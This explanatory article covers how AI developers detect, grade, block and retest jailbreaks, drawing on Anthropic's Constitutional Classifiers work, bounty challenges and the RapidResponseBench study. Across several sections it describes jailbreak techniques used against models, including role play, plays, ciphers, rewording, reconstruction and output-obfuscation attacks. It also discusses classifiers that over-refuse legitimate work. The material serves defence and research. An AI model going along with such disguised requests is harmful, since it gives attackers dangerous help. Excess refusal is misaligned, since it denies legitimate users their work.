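# How AI developers should respond to newly discovered jailbreaks

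## What a jailbreak is and what a developer can change

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its developer tried to prevent. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and add filters that catch some of what the training misses. Early chatbots were trivial to jailbreak. Jailbreaking has since become much harder, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but new jailbreaks keep turning up. Each time, the developer has to decide how much the jailbreak matters and what to change, and most changes also get in the way of people doing nothing wrong.

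As a harmless example, suppose a company trains a homework assistant to give hints but never finished answers. A pupil asks for the answer to question 4 and gets a hint. The pupil then asks for a short play in which a teacher solves question 4 at the blackboard, and the assistant writes the play, solution included. The training did not carry over when the pupil asked for the same thing in another form, though no part of the software malfunctioned. Real jailbreaks follow the same pattern. The user adds other content around a forbidden request, and the model answers what it would have refused without that content. Some jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them and is far more serious.

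### Software bugs and prompt injection

A programmer who finds the code responsible for an ordinary software bug can usually fix it for good. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the example of SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the commands whatever the text contains, and the flaw is now rare on websites. A language model, by contrast, receives one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and nothing in its design marks some tokens as instructions and others as data.

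Jailbreaks are hard to fix for a reason related to the one David C gives for attacks hidden in documents. A model learns what to refuse from training examples, which set only an approximate boundary between what to refuse and what to answer. CNAS argues that better data makes the boundary more precise, but no model generalises perfectly, so gaps remain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its model Claude Fable 5, says that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

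OpenAI's bounties for outside researchers reflect the difference. In 2024, its bug bounty rules on Bugcrowd excluded model safety issues because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In 2026, its security bounty still covers flaws that give users unauthorised access. Its public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms.

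Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the person typing is the attacker. The programmer Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins its own trusted prompt to untrusted text from outside.

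Usage varies, though. Pillar Security, a security vendor, points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters because the remedies differ. David C's main advice against prompt injection is to limit what a system can do, for example by withholding powerful tools while it reads emails from strangers. That does little against a user who wants dangerous information, because the system only has to write an answer.

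### The layers an attack must pass

Developers combine several safeguards so that if one misses an attack, another may still stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this defence in depth and includes independence in the definition, so that if one safeguard fails, the others remain. Independence is hard to achieve. For example, two filters trained on the same examples will probably miss the same disguised attacks.

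Refusal training changes the model itself, and it is the layer that failed in the homework example. Developers can also add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that label prompts or answers as allowed or blocked (some companies call them guardrails). Checking the answer makes a disguise harder to keep up, because the whole solution still appears in the answer even when it is written as a play. In an October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the classifier updates its score while the model is still writing. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its model GPT-6 Astra, that it has also added classifiers that read a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes on the way to an answer.

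The developer can also monitor conversations after they happen. Users aren't waiting for the result, so the developer can use larger and slower classifiers than would be practical during a conversation. In one version of Anthropic's 2024 plan, a model that was cheap to run would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. This is too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can reveal that people are using a jailbreak nobody has reported.

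The remaining layer limits who can use which functions. OpenAI, for example, planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Some developers have weaker defences. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that safeguards differ widely between companies, and they recommend several independent layers.

### Five steps from discovery to fix

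A response to a new jailbreak has five steps: find, confirm, grade, block and retest.

Developers rely on several channels at once to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, lists a bounty for outside researchers, the company's own monitoring, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

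To confirm a report, someone has to reproduce the attack and try variants of it. CNAS, in proposals addressed to the US government, also suggests running the attack against other companies' models. This helps establish the capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond the tools already available. Testers also need to check the quality of the answers, since an answer that looks alarming may be of limited use to an attacker. Anthropic found that many successful jailbreaks produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model gave.

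How a developer grades a jailbreak determines how urgently it should respond. Anthropic's 2025 list of considerations has four entries: how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works and across how many requests, what resources each possible response would take, and how the response would affect legitimate users. The last two concern the response rather than the danger, and a developer could reasonably leave a weak jailbreak open for a while if closing it would disrupt a great deal of ordinary work.

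Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers to block a new jailbreak within 1 to 10 days, but allowed weeks to months for attacks that call for a new kind of defence. After a fix, a developer has to test more than the reported prompt. OpenAI runs regression tests, which repeat the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that the defences still cover them. A developer also needs to run harmless requests through the new filter, because a filter that blocked everything would pass every attack test.

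### What can be changed, and at what cost

A developer can add a written rule, move a classifier's threshold, retrain the classifier, or retrain the model, in order from fastest to slowest. It can also suspend accounts, restrict access, or withdraw the model. Speed is a poor way to rank these last measures because a company can shut off an account or a whole model very quickly. Their main drawback is that people lose the use of the model.

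A written rule may be an extra instruction to the model or a filter that blocks particular phrases. Anthropic's 2024 plan reserved the instruction for cases where no proper patch was ready, and its 2025 report mentions filters that match patterns of characters as a possible extra layer. Rules need no training, but they cover only the cases their writer thought of. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword them endlessly. A phrase filter will also stop a teacher or journalist who quotes the phrase to discuss it.

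Moving a threshold is nearly as quick. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks it. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests it considers probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. If an attack is disguised so well that it scores like everyday traffic, no usable threshold will catch it.

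A developer can retrain a classifier to recognize the disguise that a jailbreak uses. The developer adds examples of the new jailbreak to the training data, often with variants generated by another model, which is called proliferation. Anthropic reported that it could build a new classifier this way in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in 1 to 2 hours, though deploying it sometimes took days. In the same test, false positives (harmless requests that the classifier blocks) rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of graduate-level biology questions. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce these errors.

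The classifier that Anthropic retrained for Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by the company's own figures, but it similarly flags more harmless requests during routine coding. To reduce the disruption, Anthropic passes blocked requests to a less capable model. Running classifiers on ordinary traffic also takes computing power, an overhead that Anthropic describes as moderate.

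Retraining the model is slower but can achieve more. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own tests, and they compare two generations of model, so they do not show how much retraining an existing model would help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Changing a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but a model that has learned to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones can make fewer errors of both kinds. Even so, OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards as a whole would sometimes block legitimate work.

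Suspending an account stops one attacker and leaves the jailbreak open to everyone else. The attacker may come back, and OpenAI's safety bounty covers ways of evading suspensions and bans, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. A mistaken suspension also cuts an innocent customer off from the whole service. OpenAI has a milder option, which is to have the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

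Restricting access burdens legitimate specialists, who have to prove who they are and wait for approval. Anthropic manually vets the users it exempts from its real-time classifiers, checking the organisation's legitimacy and information security, among other things. Vetting takes staff time, and the exemption makes accounts worth stealing, so the company also has contractors watch for leaked access keys. Withdrawing a model is the least selective measure. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, every user lost it, whatever they used it for.

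### Two kinds of complaint

A developer that adjusts its filter by hand after each complaint can undo its earlier corrections. It would naturally tighten the filter after a report that harm got through, then loosen it after a report that harmless work was blocked.

The complaints are also a biased sample, so their number is a poor guide to which error is more common or more harmful. People whose work the filter blocks notice immediately and have a reason to write in. Successful attackers keep quiet, so developers have to learn of any harm from researchers, monitoring or victims.

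The tension is worse because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests. Each day the filter blocks 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so under 1% of the requests it blocks are attacks. For attacks to make up even half of the blocked requests, the filter would have to wrongly block no more than about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

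The table compares this filter with two alternatives, which are also invented. The stricter filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests. The two-stage version sends whatever the original filter flags to a slower check, which catches 95% of the attacks and clears 99% of the harmless requests that reach it.

| Invented filter | Attacks stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks as a share of all blocks |
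|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter | 99 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Two-stage | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The stricter filter stops four more attacks a day but also blocks 10,000 more requests. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the four attacks could do, which is why grading comes before blocking. The two-stage version looks much better for users, but it lets about five more attacks through, and its figures assume that the two checks don't make the same mistakes.

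Daily totals also make all three filters look more effective than they are, because attackers can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the original filter, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. A run of blocked requests from one account is therefore a useful warning sign. It doesn't prove an attack, because false positives cluster around legitimate work that resembles misuse, and a biologist or a security engineer may trigger the same filter many times in a day.

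## Attacks in ordinary language: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

How many attacks a filter catches depends largely on how the attackers write. Some garble a request with odd characters or encipher it, while others use ordinary sentences. A conventional patch, which looks for something a known attack contains, works poorly against ordinary sentences. Attackers can paraphrase a request in countless ways, so there is no fixed string to look for. The same prompt may work only some of the time, and a harmful request can read exactly like a legitimate one. These reasons are not equally strong, and some apply just as much to ciphers.

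### Why a plain sentence is hard to patch

The number of possible variants can't explain why plain language is harder to block than ciphers, because both have a huge number. If a writer could swap each word in a ten-word sentence for any of four others, the sentence would have almost 10 million versions. Changing the word order or moving the request into a story would add more, and a developer can't list them all. For ciphers, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways of swapping the letters of the alphabet for one another.

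Some jailbreaks are easier to block because their variants have something visible in common. Enciphered text looks strange whatever it contains, so a developer can block all of it without working out what any message means. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes roughly this approach. Its prompt classifier is instructed to flag unintelligible text and any attempt to teach the model a cipher, regardless of content. Few customers need to chat in cipher, so the rule inconveniences few of them. For readable text, the classifier has to judge the meaning, and it is instructed to leave a conversation alone if nothing about it looks strange. Garbled strings fall in between. A developer can block a particular string, but an attacker with software that generates such strings can make another.

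The lack of a fixed string matters less if a filter also checks the answer, as with the homework solution written as a play. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on kinds of attack missing from the training data, and the answer classifier did better on these than on the kinds it was trained on. They suggest that the new disguises changed the prompts more than the answers, and that some made the answers worse and therefore more suspicious.

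Randomness is a weaker reason. Models usually choose each word partly by chance, so a prompt that fails once may work a minute later. If a prompt works one time in ten, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 12% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might wrongly conclude that a fix had worked. This is a good reason to repeat tests, but it applies equally to ciphers. The model's randomness also does little to help a prompt get past a filter on prompts, which should give the same text much the same score each time.

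The strongest reason is that harmful and legitimate requests can be identical. A parent who wants to check a child's homework and a pupil who wants to copy the answers may type the same sentence, and no filter that reads only that sentence can tell them apart. Ciphers raise this problem less, since hardly any parent would write in one.

Some of the overlap, though, is only apparent. One version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam benchmark but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were less able to interpret advanced chemistry. Even a larger classifier can't distinguish between two people who send the same words for different purposes. The developer has to know who is asking, so Anthropic vets some users and exempts them.

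### From a written rule to a working filter

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's attempt to train a filter on what a request means rather than its wording. Staff first write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into allowed and forbidden. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allows explanations of household products and school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The constitution for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, also had a middle category for uses that could be legitimate but relate to weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

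A language model trained to answer everything then writes the training data, since an ordinary model would refuse to write many of the examples. It writes requests that fall under each rule, along with answers, and another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these methods. They also add harmless requests.

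The system multiplies its training examples this way to deal with paraphrase. Nobody can list every wording of a request, but a classifier trained on many of them may recognise one it has not seen. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained on more data and more kinds of rewriting. In their early experiments, training the main model to resist successful attacks had worked less well. For example, resistance learned from ordinary text did not reliably carry over to code.

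The researchers fine-tune two language models on this data. One classifies the prompt, and the other estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, updating the estimate after every token the main model writes. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The answer classifier is awkward to train because each example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer. Sharma and colleagues compare the classifier's estimate with that label after every token and add up the errors. Training reduces the quantity

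L = λ·N + Σₜ E(y, pₜ)

where y is the label, pₜ is the estimated probability of harm after t tokens, and E is the error between them. N is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets how much it counts. At the start of training, pₜ is simply the score at token t. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers gradually replace it with the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the system works in use, since one high score is enough to stop an answer and the system can't take back what the user has already seen. Using it from the beginning could make training unstable.

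An answer classifier can still cut off an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, harmful information appeared before the cut-off in 1.17% of attempts, as judged by another language model.

When a new attack gets through, the right change depends on what the classifiers missed. Suppose pupils discover that the homework assistant will write a marking scheme containing every answer. The rules did not cover marking schemes, so staff would add them to the list of forbidden content, generate new examples from the amended rules, retrain the classifiers and reset the thresholds. If the pupils instead ask for the answers in a play, the rules already forbid the content and only the form is new. Amending the list would not help much, and staff would do better to add plays to the rewriting step or train on variants of the attack.

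Sharma and colleagues advise developers to update the constitution regularly as tests expose weaknesses. A model writes the training examples, so developers don't have to collect and label real attacks first. The researchers also recommend regression tests, because a retrained classifier can improve overall while getting worse against one kind of attack.

It is less clear how reliably an amendment closes a particular gap. Sharma and colleagues say they adapted their classifiers quickly when they noticed vulnerabilities during development, but their main demonstration of flexibility was a second set of classifiers built from a new constitution for chemical weapons. That is good evidence that the method transfers to another subject, but only indirect evidence that it stops a new attack on the same subject.

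### The tests of early 2025

The 2025 results come from two systems whose figures are easy to confuse. People spent thousands of hours attacking the first, a strict prototype. The well-known cost figures come from the second, a later system that Anthropic tested with automated attacks.

Anthropic received 800 applications to test the prototype and invited 405 people. About 183 of them took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that worked on all ten. The reported total of over 3,000 hours spent by participants is cautious, since the researchers' mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to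 7,417. However, they based the estimate partly on participants' own reports of their hours.

Participants submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports contained that much detail on more than six questions. None matched the unguarded model's level of detail on more than five.

A software error caused one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so retraining it would not have fixed the problem.

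The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, so it was far too strict for a real product. The researchers then built the chemical-weapons system from smaller models, with a much longer list of allowed content. They tested it on generated jailbreak attempts, including 5,681 that used techniques and disguises absent from its training. The attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. (The paper says only that it fell below 5%, and the exact figure comes from Anthropic's post.)

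This second system used 23.7% more computation than the model alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that increase would mean 38,000 more refusals daily. The increase was larger in a set of 1,000 ordinary chemistry conversations, where the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

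So the paper doesn't show that any one system both withstood thousands of hours of human attack and added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals. The closest is an improved version of the classifiers for all four kinds of weapon, which refused about 1.74% of traffic. It resisted a sample of the participants' prompts better than the prototype did, but the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

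### What rewording achieved

In the best reports from the prototype test, the two most successful strategies were rewording a forbidden question until it looked harmless and getting the model to write at great length. None of the successful attacks used established universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful intent visible.

Long answers did well partly because of the grading. For each question, the researchers had a model compile a checklist of details from an unguarded model's answers. A submitted answer earned points for each detail it contained, so a rambling answer could pass by including enough of them. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers, and that many passing answers would have been much less useful than their scores implied.

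That conclusion is convenient for the developer, but a separate measurement supports it. The researchers ran a random sample of the participants' prompts on a version of the model with no safety training and no classifiers. It gave a passing answer only about 16% of the time, probably because the participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filter. Safety training reduced the rate to about 14%, adding a classifier on prompts reduced it to 2%, and adding another on answers reduced it to 0.5%.

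Rewording can therefore work against the attacker, because the closer a request comes to a harmless one, the more likely it is to get a harmless answer. This is less of a problem for someone with enough expertise to ask innocent-looking questions and work out the rest. Anthropic considered this threat in its May 2025 safeguards report and judged it unlikely because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts, but that design goal is weaker evidence than a test would be.

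Willison objected to the goal of the test because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed concerning gaps. Anthropic has said that the protections it introduced in May 2025 do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks. It reasons that building such a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs reliable help repeatedly.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. The most successful participant got full detail on six of the ten questions, so suppose also that the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 for someone using an unguarded model. The chance of completing all 50 steps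 of a 50-step process falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million.

The result depends heavily on the number of steps. Over five steps, the same assumptions reduce the chance only from 77% to 27%. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, though the researchers acknowledge that a real attacker could notice a failure and ask again. Their argument is reasonable for long and difficult projects, but Willison's objection has more force where a few good answers would be enough to do harm.

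### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, all of whom had got past the classifiers on the first question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. It estimated that each of them needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. Even participants who had passed seven levels needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so their techniques didn't carry over to new questions without further work.

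The most successful strategies included role play, swapping harmful keywords for innocuous ones, and using ciphers and encodings. Ciphers can be hard to block even though they look odd. A blanket rule against them is simple to write, but a classifier has to recognise each one, and participants found some that got past the classifier that checks the model's answers.

Real attackers would have had a harder time for two reasons. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could keep attacking the same target. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrained the classifiers to block the attacks those people found. The challenge therefore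 measured how long a fixed defence lasts, but didn't test Anthropic's ability to respond.

### The redesign of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that beat the earlier design. In a reconstruction attack, the prompt contains a request in scattered, harmless-looking pieces, which the model puts back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer. Both were easier because one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. For example, if a pupil persuades the homework assistant to write a shopping list whose quantities are the answers to a worksheet, a filter that checks only the list will find nothing wrong.

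Disguises like these also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a graduate-level science test. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, but only to 49% under another. This difference concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt. It checks the prompt first, then assesses the answer in batches as the model writes it. In the shopping-list example, it would have both the list and the instruction that explains what the quantities mean. The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation than the earlier classifiers.

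To reduce computation, the researchers placed a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier passes suspicious exchanges to the main one rather than blocking them, so the researchers could make it very sensitive. It escalated about 10% of traffic.

In the final version, a probe replaces the smaller classifier. The probe multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The main model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model that the researchers use as an example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

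A formula this simple could easily overreact to a single word, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens during training. A harmful answer often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. The researchers therefore give most weight to errors where the probe's score for harm is highest, so that it can score a harmless opening correctly and still react to what follows.

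Probes also make different mistakes from separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less in their scores than two separate classifiers did, so combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Anthropic also claims that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

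The finished system runs the probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. It then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is a technique that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Extra computation (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
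|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no technique got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The refusal rate comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

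The saving in computation is very large and hard to dispute. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, red-teamers would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities each in the exchange classifier and the final system. They found two and one, respectively, but the difference could be partly luck. The classifiers also protected different models in different tests, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

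Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points from January 2025. By the time of the redesign, separate prompt and answer classifiers refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one. The last step made the system need much less compute but slightly increased refusals.

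A bounty also can't show how much a better-equipped attacker would achieve. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an automated attack that got past classifiers of this kind. CNAS says the attack began an era in which jailbreaks are easier to discover.

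## Blocking a family of attacks from one example: RapidResponseBench

Some attackers got past even Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, so a developer also needs a plan for the jailbreaks that succeed. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes relying on such a plan instead of seeking a perfect defence. The developer would watch for successful attacks and use the first few examples to block all similar attacks. The researchers built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to test the blocking step.

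### Robust before release, or quick to repair

The case for quick repair rests largely on the poor record of attempts to build fully robust models. A developer that waited for one might never release a model. Peng and colleagues point out that a decade of research and thousands of papers on image recognition brought limited progress against deliberately misleading pictures. Attackers publicly broke one of the best defences for language models within hours of its release. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried only to stop a model from helping people make bombs, and found that safety training, training on attacks and classifiers were all inadequate even for this narrow task.

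Repair can also work with mediocre defences if an attacker needs a lot of help. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay written mostly by Greenblatt (2024), illustrates this with a biological weapon that takes 100 queries to develop. Suppose a monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous query, and the company bans and reports a user the first time it catches one. The chance of catching the user within 100 queries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

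That figure is less reassuring when there are many attackers. With 200, the chance that at least one finished would be about 70%. The essay suggests shutting down the service or strengthening the monitor if more than three investigations are open at once. The calculation also treats each query as an independent chance of detection, but a user who found a disguise that the monitor misses would probably keep evading it. Greenblatt hopes that users would be banned before they could find such a disguise by trial and error.

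Robustness before release matters most when a developer can't undo a mistake. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run the model privately and strip out its safety training. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* treats this as a special case because the company can no longer monitor users or withdraw access. Redwood Research says its own approach would not help there. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* argues that the risk of severe harm can justify fairly blunt restrictions on what a model can do, even when the company keeps control of it. For lesser harms, GovAI prefers measures that limit or respond to the damage, since these usually interfere less with beneficial uses.

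A developer can combine prevention and repair. Anthropic described its 2025 protections as making jailbreaks harder, detecting the ones that succeed and improving the defences in response. The disagreement is about how much risk a developer can leave to repair, which depends partly on how well repairs based on a few examples work.

### The design of the benchmark

RapidResponseBench uses six families of attack: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. For each family, the researchers prepared attacks for training the defences, further attacks of the same kind, and attacks from an altered version that was not used in training. The altered versions simulate an attacker modifying a jailbreak after a patch. The altered Cipher attacks, for example, use a different code.

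Each of these sets covers 100 harmful requests, and no request appears in more than one set, so a defence can't do well just by memorising which requests are forbidden. However, the researchers chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker would study the updated filter and rework an attack until it got through.

All five defences use proliferation, in which a language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request. If a pupil gets an answer out of the homework assistant by asking for a play, the model might write requests for plays about a chemistry problem or a history essay. A filter trained on these variants is more likely to learn to flag the play format rather than the subject. The researchers requested about 1,000 variants per family, but some were useless because they strayed from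 the harmful request.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Performance on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Retrains an existing filter on attacks and harmless prompts | Best of the five, and only a little worse than on familiar attacks |
| Generated text patterns | Blocks prompts that contain certain sequences of characters | Much worse than on familiar attacks |
| Classifier on embeddings | Converts each prompt to a list of numbers and draws a boundary between attacks and harmless prompts | Much worse than on familiar attacks |
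| Examples in the classifier's prompt | Shows the filter the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt | Holds up better than patterns or embeddings |
| Protective suffix | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on familiar attacks |

The researchers tested the defences on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model already had Meta's Llama Guard 2 checking its prompts, and none of the defences checked its answers. Filtering only prompts adds little delay and lets users read an answer while the model is still writing it, but it gives up the advantage that answer classifiers showed against unfamiliar disguises.

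To measure the cost to ordinary users, the researchers counted refusals on WildChat, a public collection of real queries to ChatGPT.

### What one example per family achieved

With one observed example per family, the fine-tuned classifier reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on altered ones, averaged over the three models. These are relative reductions, so if half of all attacks had succeeded before the update, 0.2% of familiar attacks and 3.2% of altered attacks would succeed after it. An attacker who modified the jailbreak would then succeed 16 times as often as one who reused it, but still far less often than before the update.

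Most of the benefit depended on proliferation. Without generated variants, the fine-tuned classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks, across both familiar and altered ones. With the full set of variants, the average fell to about 1.3%. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating examples, so the improvement came from more varied examples, not from more training. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. Attack success fell by about 40% from the weakest model to the strongest, and the improvement was not steady.

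Text patterns also did well on familiar attacks, reducing their success more than 15-fold after one example per family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five tries to write a pattern for each attack or variant. The researchers kept a pattern only if it matched the attack and none of a set of harmless prompts. The defense then blocked any prompt that matched at least one of these patterns.

Patterns probably struggled with altered attacks because they match characters, not meaning. Attacks in one family often put the same wording around different requests, so a pattern that matches the wording can catch all of them, but it may fail if the wording changes. For example, a pattern that looks for "play" near "teacher" would catch the pupil's trick whatever the homework question, but it would miss a request for a radio script. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, and its earlier training gives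 it some basis for treating a radio script as similar to a play.

More variants also helped the patterns and the embeddings, but only halved the success rates of attacks against them. Without variants, the protective suffix did better than the patterns and the fine-tuned classifier, but it hardly improved as the researchers added them. A developer that compared the defences without variants could therefore have picked the wrong one.

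All five defences refused more WildChat queries than the original system did, though the fine-tuned classifier added very few refusals. After training it, the researchers set its threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their earlier level. The test rather favoured this defence because its harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may have done well partly by adapting to that dataset. WildChat's queries had also been through automated moderation, which probably removed many of the borderline requests that are hardest to classify. When Anthropic later retrained its own classifiers in a similar way, the extra false positives were in advanced biology, where harmless and harmful questions are much more alike.

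The exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems, because the models and attacks date from 2023 and 2024 and newer defences also check the model's answers. The comparison between defences is more likely to still apply, because it follows from what each one can detect.

### Later tests and extensions

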